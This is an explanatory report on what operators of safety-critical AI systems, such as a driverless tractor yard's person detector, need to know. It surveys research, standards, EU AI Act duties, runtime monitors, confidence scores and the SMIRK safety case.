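Suppose the yard company fences off the lanes and keeps everyone out while the tractors are running. The detector can now fail without hurting anyone, so operators don't need to know about capes or crouching. They do need to know that the yard's safety depends on a locked gate, and that propping it open for ten minutes to let a van through invalidates the whole safety argument. In other cases a failure only looks harmless. Adelard give the example of AI that produces logs or diagnostics and controls nothing. An operator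 may still act on its output, so they need to know that it came from AI and how to interpret it.

When operators are supposed to catch failures, they need to know the signs, how long they have and how to respond. Adelard divide this work into stages, the first of which is problem detection, the concern that "something may be wrong". The operator passes this concern to somebody who can investigate whether there was an error and what caused it. The yard's operator has to notice the problem, stop the tractor and report it, while the duty engineer has to explain the failure. Adelard want operators to raise concerns even if the investigation then finds no fault, so the brief tells the operator to stop a tractor for a cape that might be harmless.

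The argument from greater benefit is the least familiar. For example, a robot might inspect a radioactive area so that a worker doesn't have to, but sometimes get stuck and need a worker to fetch it. Adelard point out that recovering from a failure can be more dangerous than the task that the AI took over. If 20 manual inspections a month would give workers a total of 20 units of radiation dose, and each rescue gives them four, the robot reduces the dose only if it needs fewer than five rescues a month. Operators are the first to know how many rescues there have been, but they can't tell whether the robot is still reducing the dose unless somebody has told them about the limit of five. They also need to know which failures nobody is expected to catch, so that they don't assume a safeguard is there.

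Adelard expect real systems to combine these arguments. If the yard fences its lanes at night and opens them to people by day, the operator has to know which argument applies on the current shift.

### How much operators should understand

A brief can give operators only instructions, or it can also partly explain how the system works. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), by a working group of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, calls for warnings that require "minimal understanding" of how an AI system processes data. People usually have to intervene under stress, in a situation they have rarely met, and the group attributes many past accidents to people who could not adapt fast enough. It asks designers to ensure that every failure they foresee has a human response that will make the system safe in time.

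Adelard expect more of operators. For highly autonomous systems, they want supervisors who actively look for symptoms and can diagnose or respond to what they find. In their deliberately medical language, a "pathology" is an unwanted behaviour of the AI, such as a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and a "symptom" is something a person can observe. Some pathologies have no visible symptoms, and a wrong but plausible output is the hardest to spot. Adelard's list of useful competences includes knowing how AI systems work and fail, judging the quality of data, and being able, in a sense, to do the AI's task by hand.

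The two positions overlap. IET also want operators to know which situations to be alert to, what the system cannot do and where its behaviour is unknown. Adelard accept that operators may respond to symptoms instead of diagnosing them, and call for more research into the competences operators need. The two still disagree about how far to rely on the operator's own reasoning.

What operators must know depends on how much time they have and whether the engineers foresaw the failure. When a tractor fails to brake, the operator has three seconds, and wondering why would probably use them up. IET are right that the operator needs a clear signal and one button in that case. But no warning sounds when contractors arrive in capes, and if the engineers never thought of capes, they can't have prepared a response. Somebody has to connect what is on the screen with how the detector works, so Adelard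 are right about this case.

The operator needs very little theory to make that connection. One sentence may be enough: "The detector learned what people look like from recordings made in this yard, and it may miss people who look different." Unlike a list of forbidden clothing, this sentence gives the operator a reason to worry about a man carrying a sheet of plywood, even though the brief doesn't mention plywood.

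People are poor judges of what is difficult for a detector, so the operator's reasoning is good enough to stop a tractor but not to keep one running. A needless stop wastes a few minutes, while a wrong decision to carry on could kill somebody. It therefore makes sense to let operators stop the tractors on suspicion but allow only an engineer with test results to clear them to restart. The operator can't get the answer from the detector either because, in Adelard's view, current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced a particular output.

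Fuller diagnosis suits work in which people have time and can check the output for themselves, as pathologists can when they study a slide. *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues at Google, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI assistant's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the assistant's general strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it to do, and its "point of view", such as whether it tended to grade cancers severely. They compared this with what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion.

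The study recorded what pathologists wanted, which may not be what helps them. In a follow-up that came closer to testing what helps, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) wrote introductory slides for 20 pathologists, who then graded biopsies with and without the assistant. Common performance measures were of little use to the pathologists, who didn't know how to turn them into decisions. They had no figures for their own accuracy on each type of case, so they couldn't tell when to prefer the assistant's judgement.

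The team therefore added an explicit strategy to the slides, advising pathologists who were hesitating between grade groups 1 and 2 to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it was group 1. General pathologists tend to overgrade some of the mildest cancers, putting them in group 2 instead of group 1, and the assistant was better at telling the two apart. Many of the pathologists later described this strategy as the most valuable part of the material.

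Of the 17 who completed a survey at the end, nine mentioned the strategy and eight did not. The nine who mentioned it graded 71 per cent of cases correctly without the assistant and 78 per cent with it, a gain of seven percentage points. The other eight went from 69 to 72 per cent, a gain of three. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the event and do not claim that the strategy caused the difference. More conscientious pathologists may have both remembered more and used the assistant better. Still, the result is a reason to prefer lines that link something the operator notices to something the operator can do.

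The work also exposed gaps in what the developers knew. For instance, pathologists asked how the model performed on crushed tissue, and the team could not answer because nobody had labelled which images showed it. Different engineers knew about different odd mistakes the model made. When the team asked one engineer what inputs a model used, the engineer replied "images and metadata". The team got more useful answers by asking what information a doctor would normally consider that the model lacked.

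The yard's engineers could ask the same kind of question. An operator might learn from the repair schedule or the radio that people are about to kneel behind a trailer, but the detector has access to neither. The second line of the brief should ideally give the miss rate for people who crouch, which the manufacturer has hardly measured. If the engineers draft the brief before testing ends, they still have time to measure it.

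Researchers have not settled what a first introduction to an AI system should contain. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about this question in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, because they thought little was yet known about how to present such systems to people without a technical background.

### Writing lines that people can use

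A brief can contain the right facts and still fail because of how somebody has written it. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, suggest judging safety communication by four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice set out for cooperative conversation:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** say only what you believe to be true and have adequate evidence for.
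- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscure or ambiguous words.

Kaas and Habli put relevance first, because what is relevant depends on the listener. They illustrate this with imagined conversations about an AI system that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. A clinician asks which features of the patient the system uses, and the developer replies that it mainly uses those a clinician would expect, such as the level of sedation. The developer could truthfully add that this ranking of features is an average over all the training data, but Kaas and Habli think this could make the answer less relevant to the clinician.

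Here is a line that an engineer might write for the yard:

> Detection performance may degrade under out-of-distribution appearance conditions. Validated recall exceeds 99.9%.

Most operators would not understand "out-of-distribution appearance conditions", so the line fails on manner. It includes a percentage the operator can't use and omits what to do, so it fails on quantity. It mentions nothing an operator might see on a screen, so it is hardly relevant. Whether it fails on quality is less clear, because the figure is true of the test recordings, but an operator will probably take it to apply to today's yard, including the people in capes, for whom there is no evidence.

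A better version would be:

> We have not tested whether tractors stop for people in capes or ponchos. If you see someone wearing one, stop the tractors nearby and call the duty engineer.

Nobody knows whether tractors stop for people in capes. An earlier draft of the brief might have begun with the shorter and more alarming "Tractors do not stop for people in capes", but the first time a tractor did brake for one, the operator would have a reason to distrust the rest of the brief.

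The maxims need some adjustment for operator briefs, because Kaas and Habli assume that the speaker is trying to persuade the listener of a true claim, that the system is safe. In one of their conversations, a patient asks how the clinician can be sure of the prediction, and the clinician answers that the system only assists and that its predictions agree with clinical judgement. That answer may suit the patient, but it would do harm in an operator brief, which is meant to help people notice when the claim has stopped being true. This difference in purpose changes what counts as relevant. Kaas and Habli also rely on invented conversations and have not shown that operators will act on a line that satisfies the maxims, so the maxims are best used as a checklist for editing.

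A well-written brief is also of little use if the safety case behind it is poor. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

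Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other safety cases. Many were too long, used obscure language and lacked input from the people who operated the equipment. He recommended calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of arguing that there was none. He also wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. By "home-grown" he meant that the organisation should write the case itself, using its own knowledge of the equipment, instead of routinely paying outsiders.

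The same can happen to an operator brief. A consultant could produce the yard's four lines in a morning from the safety case alone, and an assessor might accept them. But the consultant would not know, as an operator would, that the gate camera is too far away to show clothing in the rain, or that repair crews often start work without radioing anyone. Either fact would change what the brief has to tell people to do.

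## What standards, regulators and law require operators to know

The yard company has good reasons to write an operator brief, but it may also want to know whether any standard or law obliges it to, and how much its operators would then have to know. Documents on AI safety use much the same words about operators, such as "competence", "limitations" and "oversight", for very different amounts of knowledge. Three levels help to tell them apart:

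- Limits of use: where, when and how the system may run. In the yard, these are the marked lanes, 15 km/h, and no fog or snow.
- Failures: how the system can go wrong inside those limits, and how that would look. The detector may miss somebody in a cape, and no alarm will sound.
- The safety argument: why anybody believes the system is safe, and which parts of the reasoning depend on the operator. The yard's safety case counts on the operator to stop a tractor within about three seconds.

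An operator can know a lot at one level and nothing at another. For example, an operator who can recite every limit may see nothing wrong with a cape on a clear morning, and one who has heard about capes may still not know that a safety case relies on the operator personally.

Most of the documents below are voluntary, but a company cannot always ignore them. The IET explains that British enforcing authorities expect companies to demonstrate that a system is safe. Companies normally do this for established technology by following standards and recognised codes of good practice, and where none exist they can argue from first principles. The IET adds that AI has no generally agreed norms of good safety practice yet. A company therefore can't assume that following one of these documents is enough.

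### Standards written for engineers

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety-related systems, and several industries have their own versions of it. Its 2010 edition requires everyone with responsibilities in any phase of a system's life to be competent to carry them out. Competence here covers training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications. Operation is one of those phases, so this includes the yard's operator. The company must also plan how people will operate the system, including the actions and restrictions that keep it safe during start-up, normal running, foreseeable disturbances, faults and shutdown.

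Procedures work well for faults that set off a warning. If a tractor's brake pressure drops, a light comes on and the operator turns to the procedure for low brake pressure. But when the detector misses somebody, its output looks exactly like the output for an empty lane and sets off no warning. This is called a silent failure, and it gives the operator no cue to turn to a procedure. The company could treat contractors in capes as a foreseeable disturbance and write a procedure for them, but somebody would have to anticipate the capes first. The methods in conventional standards don't help much with anticipating such cases. The IET describes these methods as very different from the ones developers use for AI, and expects companies to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments.

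ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, was ISO and IEC's first attempt to connect functional safety with AI. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. The full text is for sale, and the public summary describes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The summary does not mention operators. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Its third part was still a committee draft in April 2026, so national bodies could still change the text.

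ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024 and also for sale, covers AI in road vehicles. Its public summary concerns unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors or weaknesses in the vehicle's AI elements. The standard is mainly for companies that develop vehicles and their parts, and the summary does not mention what a driver or safety driver should understand.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, comes closer to the subject because it requires a safety case, in which the manufacturer must supply claims, arguments and evidence on a long list of topics. But the standard is for products that run without human supervision, so a supervisor's knowledge is largely outside its scope. It is therefore a poor fit for the yard's tractors, which depend on a supervisor.

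*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022), a voluntary document from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, sets objectives at three scales: the individual computation, the architecture around it and the complete platform, such as a car. The club expects companies to provide evidence that they have met each objective, or to justify treating it lightly. One objective is that the system should tolerate inputs in use that are inconsistent with its training inputs. For the yard, this would mean that either the detector or something around it can cope with a cape.

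That is a better solution than a vigilant operator, if engineers can achieve it, and it means that most of the effort goes into the machine. The document includes groups of objectives on providing information and on people, but it deliberately leaves out staff competence, which SCSC regard as a matter for the whole organisation's safety management. SCSC also acknowledge that the objectives are based more on theory than on practice, although several projects have applied them.

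### Guidance on operators' competence

IET's guide covers operators in more detail than any of these standards. It requires a responsible person to make sure that the system runs only in environments where it is known to work, and the operator to understand "what situations they need to be alert to" so that they can correct abnormal behaviour. In the yard, the shift manager who inspects the lanes for snow does the first job, and the operator who looks out for capes does the second. The guide therefore covers both the limits of use and the failures, but does not necessarily require one person to understand both.

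The IET guide also advises designers to check that their expectations of users are consistent with the users' experience and capability, including their physical and mental alertness. The yard would probably fail this check, because Claim 3 assumes that an operator can stay alert at six screens for a whole shift. An assessor who applied the check could reject the claim without looking at the operator's training record.

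The IET guide notes that the basic competence requirements of IEC 61508 apply to AI too, including an understanding of the technology's limitations and "the need to justify the safety argument". This comes in a list of points about the people who develop a system. Developers have to justify the argument to an assessor, but the passage doesn't require them to explain it to control room staff. Elsewhere, IET raise the open question of how the supplier of an AI product will give end users the information they need to maintain safety.

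The UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has examined operators' competence in more detail. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) concluded that the regulator's safety principles were sound but that the guidance beneath them would need interpretation before anyone could apply it to machine learning. Adelard's 2026 report for ONR drew six operator competences from the existing literature. The last column of the table applies them to the yard.

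| Competence | What it covers | A use for it in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Digital literacy | Using digital technology well, and noticing and resolving problems with it | Noticing that a camera feed has frozen |
| Computational literacy | Algorithms, logic, and how hardware and software interact | Understanding that a new software version can change which people the detector misses |
| AI and data literacy | How AI works, its limits and how it fails; judging data and spotting bias | Connecting a cape with the recordings used in training |
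| Linguistic literacy | Ambiguity and nuance, especially with language models | Little, unless the company adds a chatbot to the control room |
| Ethical literacy | Transparency, accountability and fairness | Asking whether the detector misses some groups of people more often than others |
| Knowledge of the application | Being able, in a sense, to do the AI's task by hand or with conventional tools | Judging from a picture whether a tractor ought to brake |

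The list covers failures well through AI and data literacy, and it covers the limits of use through knowledge of the application. But it describes a well-educated user of AI in general, so an operator could have all six competences without knowing of the yard's ten-line safety case or the assumption about what people look like.

Adelard treat the list as provisional. They call for research into competences and into what a system must provide, beyond explanations of its outputs, so that operators can detect AI errors. The report is commissioned research, not a regulation, so an inspector could not fault a company for ignoring the list. Companies can still learn from it that nobody has yet shown which of the six competences help an operator catch a failure.

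Adelard's report also says that, for situational awareness, operators should know the system's current state, any recent changes to it and the conditions it has been running in, and should use the same terms for these things as the system does. A training course can't supply this knowledge because it changes from day to day. For example, if maintenance staff moved a camera overnight, the operator needs to know before the shift starts.

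The other is the form of involvement, of which Adelard distinguish three. With a human "in command", the system acts only on request. A human "in the loop" approves all the system's decisions, or the important ones. A human "on the loop" supervises and steps in when necessary. Adelard think that having a human approve decisions is the most realistic arrangement for nuclear sites. The yard's operator is on the loop and never sees most of the detector's decisions. Someone who approves each output needs to know when to doubt it, but the yard's operator also needs to know when to worry even though there is no output to look at.

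### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, turns some of this into legal duties. Most of the relevant duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used for safety. The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the "provider", and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". For the yard, the manufacturer would be the provider and the yard company would be the deployer. The operator is one of the "natural persons" to whom the deployer assigns human oversight.

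Providers must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what the instructions have to contain, including:

- the intended purpose of the system;
- the accuracy that the provider measured in testing, the metrics used, and known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may endanger health and safety;
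- where appropriate, details of the input data and of the data used for training and testing;
- the measures for human oversight;
- maintenance, and how often it is needed.

These items would cover much of the yard's operator brief. The intended purpose would include the marked lanes and the speed limit, and a greasy lens is a foreseeable circumstance that affects accuracy. The instructions must mention clothing if the manufacturer has tested it or could reasonably have foreseen a problem with it, but otherwise they can omit capes and still comply.

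The instructions are also written for the deployer, who must be able to understand them. An engineer at the yard company may find the accuracy figures clear, but the pathologists in Google's onboarding study could not turn such figures into decisions, and an operator may have the same difficulty. Somebody in the company still has to translate the instructions for the control room, a step Article 13 does not cover.

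Human oversight has its own provision, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so as to detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
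- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or something similar.

Article 14 clearly covers failures as well as the limits of use. A manufacturer that told operators only about lanes, speed and fog would have difficulty showing that they could detect unexpected performance. However, the article concerns what the system and its accompanying measures enable people to do, and a provider can make understanding possible without any operator acquiring it. Experiments are needed to determine whether such oversight works in practice.

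Together, the two articles come close to requiring a manufacturer to explain part of its safety argument. The instructions must describe the oversight measures, so a manufacturer that relies on an operator to stop the tractors has to tell the yard company so. Boeing did not tell pilots even that much about MCAS. But neither article expressly requires the manufacturer to say how much of the safety claim depends on the operator, or that the operator has three seconds to act. A lenient reader of Article 13 might accept "The operator monitors the tractors and stops them when necessary."

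### What the deployer owes its operators

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's own duties. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This wording is unchanged after the amendments of July 2026, as shown in the text reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

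"Authority" and "support" matter as much as knowledge. An operator who stops a tractor for a cape and then has to justify the delay to an angry shift manager may lack the authority the article requires. A company that adds a seventh tractor without adding a second operator may be withdrawing the necessary support. The article does not list what training must cover, so a deployer has to work that out from the instructions and the demands of the job.

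Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to consider that using it according to the instructions may create a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty implicitly depends on operators' knowledge. If nobody recognises that capes are a problem, the yard company will probably have no reason to consider the system a risk, and the duty to suspend its use may never arise.

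To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The tractors' input data are pictures of whoever is in the yard, so a company that decides who may enter, and in what clothes, arguably controls part of that data. It would then have a legal reason to hand out close-fitting waterproofs. The drafters may have had databases in mind, though, and a company would need legal advice before relying on this reading.

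Employers who use a high-risk system at work must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. This duty would cover the gate staff and the repair crew. But the employer would only have to tell them that the system is in use, not that it may miss them when they kneel.

All organisations that provide or deploy AI, high-risk or not, also have a general duty concerning "AI literacy". From February 2025, they had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly to reduce the burden on smaller companies. Organisations now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but the new text states that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. A general course on AI could satisfy this duty without mentioning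 the system that the operator supervises.

### Dates, and the odd position of machinery

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, or later for AI in regulated products, but the amending regulation postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system.

| Operator | How the rules reach them | Date |
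|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator whose AI is a safety component in a water supply | The AI Act, for the uses listed in its Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Clinician using high-risk AI in a medical device | The AI Act, for products covered by laws in Section A of its Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Remote operator of high-risk AI machinery | Matching requirements in the EU's machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
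| Pilot using AI in the cockpit | Aviation rules that take the AI Act's requirements into account | When the aviation rules take effect |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the first two dates are fixed whether or not standards have appeared, so companies should not count on another postponement. The standard that matters most to operators may be prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still under development when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, issued its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) as interim advice. The European Commission must also publish guidelines on how to apply the articles about instructions, oversight and deployers' duties.

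Many operators will work for years with systems that the Act does not cover. It applies to a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, what counts is when the type and model first went on the market, not when the individual unit did. A hospital could therefore buy an AI device in 2031 and receive no instructions under Article 13, because the manufacturer sold the first identical unit before August 2028. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

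A person detector on a driverless tractor in an EU container yard would fit the AI Act's definition of a safety component, because it exists to prevent injury. But Articles 13, 14 and 26 would not apply to it directly, because the amending regulation moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission has to add equivalent health and safety requirements to the machinery regulation instead. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

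The regulation lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery requirements must reflect. The list includes the section containing Articles 13 and 14, so the tractors' manufacturer should eventually have similar duties on instructions and oversight. It omits Article 26, which contains the explicit duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the tractors count as high-risk machinery, the yard company may therefore never have that duty under the Act. A water company with a comparable control room will have it from December 2027.

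Existing workplace law fills some of the gap. Under Britain's Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, employers must give people who use work equipment adequate information and, where appropriate, written instructions. These must cover the conditions of use, foreseeable abnormal situations and what to do in them, and any lessons from experience with the equipment. EU law contains similar duties. The rules long predate today's AI and don't mention training data, but "foreseeable abnormal situations" is a good description of most of the yard's operator brief. Once the company has learned that capes may be a problem, it would struggle to explain why it had not told its operators.

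The IET points out that British employees, including operators, have a legal duty to take reasonable care for their own safety and that of others. It also asks, without answering, whether an operator should count as negligent if an AI system they oversee causes harm they neither intended nor permitted. This gives the yard's operator a strong reason to want to see claim 3. Without seeing it, they could be blamed for failing at a task whose difficulty only the engineers had calculated.

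### Aviation and defence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing aviation's counterpart to the AI Act's requirements. Its first proposal, which is not yet binding, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published the proposal in November 2025, closed public comments in March 2026, and had not yet responded to them as of September. The proposal covers AI that assists or cooperates with people, and includes general standards on human factors. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

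EASA is moving towards covering arrangements like the yard's. In June 2026 it extended its concept paper, a forerunner of the rules, to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be in a remote location or not present at all. People who see less of a system directly depend more on what they have been told about it.

In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA say that users, organisations and authorities need to know a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs to understand it. Including assumptions is unusual, since the other documents mostly refer to limitations or foreseeable circumstances. But the paper gives one list for all three groups, so an airline could give the assumptions to its engineers and only the limitations to its pilots. EASA also want a workable human role, with training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and warn that placing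 a human "in the loop" is not enough.

A 2024 directive, JSP 936, governs how the UK Ministry of Defence develops and uses AI. It puts into practice ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which is that the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. The ministry says the depth of understanding depends on a person's role. That understanding may include the right environment for a system, when not to use it, how well it performs and how it can fail. A military operator may therefore need to know a system's limits and how it can fail, though not the reasoning in its safety case.

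### The documents compared

The table shows what each document requires or recommends that operators know. For the two ISO documents, it reflects the public summaries.

| Document | Force | Limits of use | Failures | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Voluntary, but established good practice | Yes | Foreseeable faults and disturbances | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
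| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Supervisors largely out of scope | Supervisors largely out of scope | Manufacturers must supply one |
| SCSC objectives | Voluntary | Staff competence left out | Staff competence left out | Staff competence left out |
| IET guide | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | For developers only |
| Adelard report for ONR | Research | Yes | Yes | No |
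| EASA paper | Statement of approach | Yes | Partly, through training, alerting and recovery | Assumptions, for users, organisations and authorities together |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes, including known and foreseeable risks | Only the oversight measures |
| Work equipment regulations | Law in force | Yes | Foreseeable abnormal situations | No |
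| JSP 936 and its principles | Mandatory within the Ministry of Defence | Yes, depending on role | Yes, depending on role | No |

None of these documents expressly requires operators to understand the safety argument. Those that cover the argument treat it as something engineers must provide to an assessor.

This matters less for the yard than it might seem, because most of the operator brief is about limits and failures. The lines on unusual clothing, crouching people and dirty cameras would each help the company meet some duty. The exception is the fourth line, which is about how the yard's safety depends on operators being able to watch all six tractors. A company could comply with every document in the table and still omit both that line and the three-second figure behind claim 3.

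## Recognising that an assumption has failed

The yard's operator brief lists things to watch for, such as people in capes and smeared camera lenses. An operator who has read it still has to notice one of them on six screens where nearly everything is normal. Automatic monitors can do part of this work, but their warnings usually go to a person. Adelard point out that a conventional system is unlikely to exist that could take over the AI's task.

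### From a suspicion to a correction

Adelard describe the handling of an AI error as a sequence of five stages. An operator first senses that something may be wrong (problem detection), then realises that an output, or the system's general behaviour, is wrong (error detection). Somebody then works out where the error lies and what caused it (explanation), stops it from doing more harm (control), and changes the system so that it doesn't happen again (correction).

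Suppose that on a wet morning, tractor 4 brakes a few metres later than usual for a contractor in a cape. An operator who knows only that tractors stop for people may see nothing wrong. Adelard say that problem detection depends greatly on experience, and an experienced operator might feel that the braking was late. An operator who knows that nobody wore a cape in the test recordings has a reason for concern as soon as contractors in capes walk through the gate, so the sequence can start before there is an error to detect.

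To confirm a suspected error, the operator has to compare what happened with what should have happened. Late braking is hard to judge by eye, but an operator who knows that the safety case relies on the detector finding people at 25 metres can replay the video and use the lane markings to check whether it did.

The explanation could be wet concrete, worn brakes, a greasy lens or the cape. Each corresponds to an assumption in the safety case, so the list of assumptions is also a list of possible causes. The brakes or the lens are more likely if tractor 4 is late for everybody, and the detector is more likely if several tractors are late only for people in capes. The duty engineer has to do the technical analysis, and Adelard want the system to support this by keeping logs and making results traceable to the data behind them. A report of "late for capes, normal for everyone else, on two tractors"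 gives the engineer a much better starting point than "tractor 4 was slow".

The yard's operator should stop the tractor without waiting for an explanation, although Adelard list explanation before control. Knowing the assumptions then helps the operator decide what else to stop. A greasy lens affects one tractor, while a cape affects all six because they share a detector. An operator who blames tractor 4 may take it out of service and leave the other five running among the same contractors.

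Correction might mean new training data and tests, or a rule about clothing at the gate. Until then the problem remains, even if the rain stops and nobody wears a cape for a month. An operator who knows why the capes mattered is less likely to think the dry weather has solved it.

### What monitors can and cannot detect

Adelard divide monitors into three kinds, by whether they check the environment, the model's internal state or its behaviour. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the same division in the safety-argument templates they wrote for Dstl, where each kind of monitor has its own branch of the argument.

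An environment monitor checks whether the inputs and surroundings are within the operating domain. The operator can learn from its warning that conditions have changed, but not whether the detector has made a mistake. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish gross differences, which a simple sensor can measure, from subtle ones that need several inputs and some analysis. A photocell, for example, can detect when it is too dark to fly a drone. The yard's visibility meter is also a simple sensor, and it cannot warn the operator about capes.

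A health monitor checks for signs that the model's output may be unreliable. One method makes many slightly altered copies of an input, changing mainly the features that mattered most to the output, and measures how often the output stays the same. If a person detector finds someone in a picture and in 95 of 100 altered copies, the score is 0.95. The operator can take a low score as a sign that the result is fragile. A high score may be of little use, because a model can be consistently wrong. If the detector misses a person in a cape in the original picture and in all 100 copies, the score is still 1. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advise against using this method to detect unfamiliar inputs.

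A behaviour monitor compares outputs or actions with set limits and warns the operator when the machine has crossed one or is about to. Like the yard's speed limiter, it cannot catch a wrong action within those limits, such as driving at 12 km/h towards a mechanic kneeling in the lane.

More recent work tries to combine these signals. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance studied the object detector of a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025). They used hazard analysis to list conditions that could make the detector fail, including fog, rain, poor lighting and speed. They linked these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each quantity affects the probabilities of the others. As the car drives, sensor readings update an estimate of how likely the detector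 is to work correctly.

This could help an operator because a low estimate would come with a cause, such as fog, that the operator can see and that also appears in the safety argument. But the network contains only the conditions that engineers have listed, so a person wearing a cape would not change the estimate unless the engineers had included clothing.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability

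Unless someone has calibrated the confidence scores, a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten results with that score are correct.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a network that produces two numbers for each input, a prediction P and a confidence c. During training the developers know the true answer, T, and they measure the network's error on an adjusted prediction:

**adjusted prediction = cP + (1 − c)T**

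A low c moves the adjusted prediction towards the truth, so training tends to lower c where P is likely to be wrong. The developers also penalise low values, since otherwise c could fall to zero everywhere.

The resulting c depends on the penalty's weight. For example, T is 1 for a picture of a person. If P is 0.3 and the error and penalty use the usual logarithmic formulas, the best c is 0.48 with a penalty weight of 0.5 and 0.71 with a weight of 1, although the prediction is equally bad in both cases.

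A score like this can still separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and Bloomfield and colleagues consider it usable in an environment monitor. But developers have to run tests to set the threshold below which the monitor warns, and repeat them whenever the model changes. More generally, Adelard say confidence values "should not be interpreted as a probability" or used in reliability calculations. A warning light that comes on below a tested threshold would mislead the yard's operator less than a score shown to two decimal places.

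### SMIRK, a monitor inside a safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that stops a simulated car for pedestrians. The team followed AMLAS and considered two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking hard for something else ("ghost braking"). They judged that a driver could make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could do nothing about sudden ghost braking. The safety requirements therefore include both identifying pedestrians and rejecting false detections that do not resemble the training data.

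A monitor meets the second requirement using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into fewer numbers (here 1,024) and rebuilds it. The autoencoder rebuilds pictures well if they are similar to its training data and badly if they are not. If the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

An independent team tested SMIRK on simulated pictures that the developers had not used. For objects within 80 metres, the results were:

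| | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The detector alone made a false detection in 0.21 per cent of pictures, twice the permitted rate, although the developers had set its confidence threshold to keep within that rate on their own data. Adding the monitor brought false detections within the limit but increased the number of missed pedestrians fourteenfold, which was still within the required limit for misses. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK began to brake every time and avoided all but two collisions.

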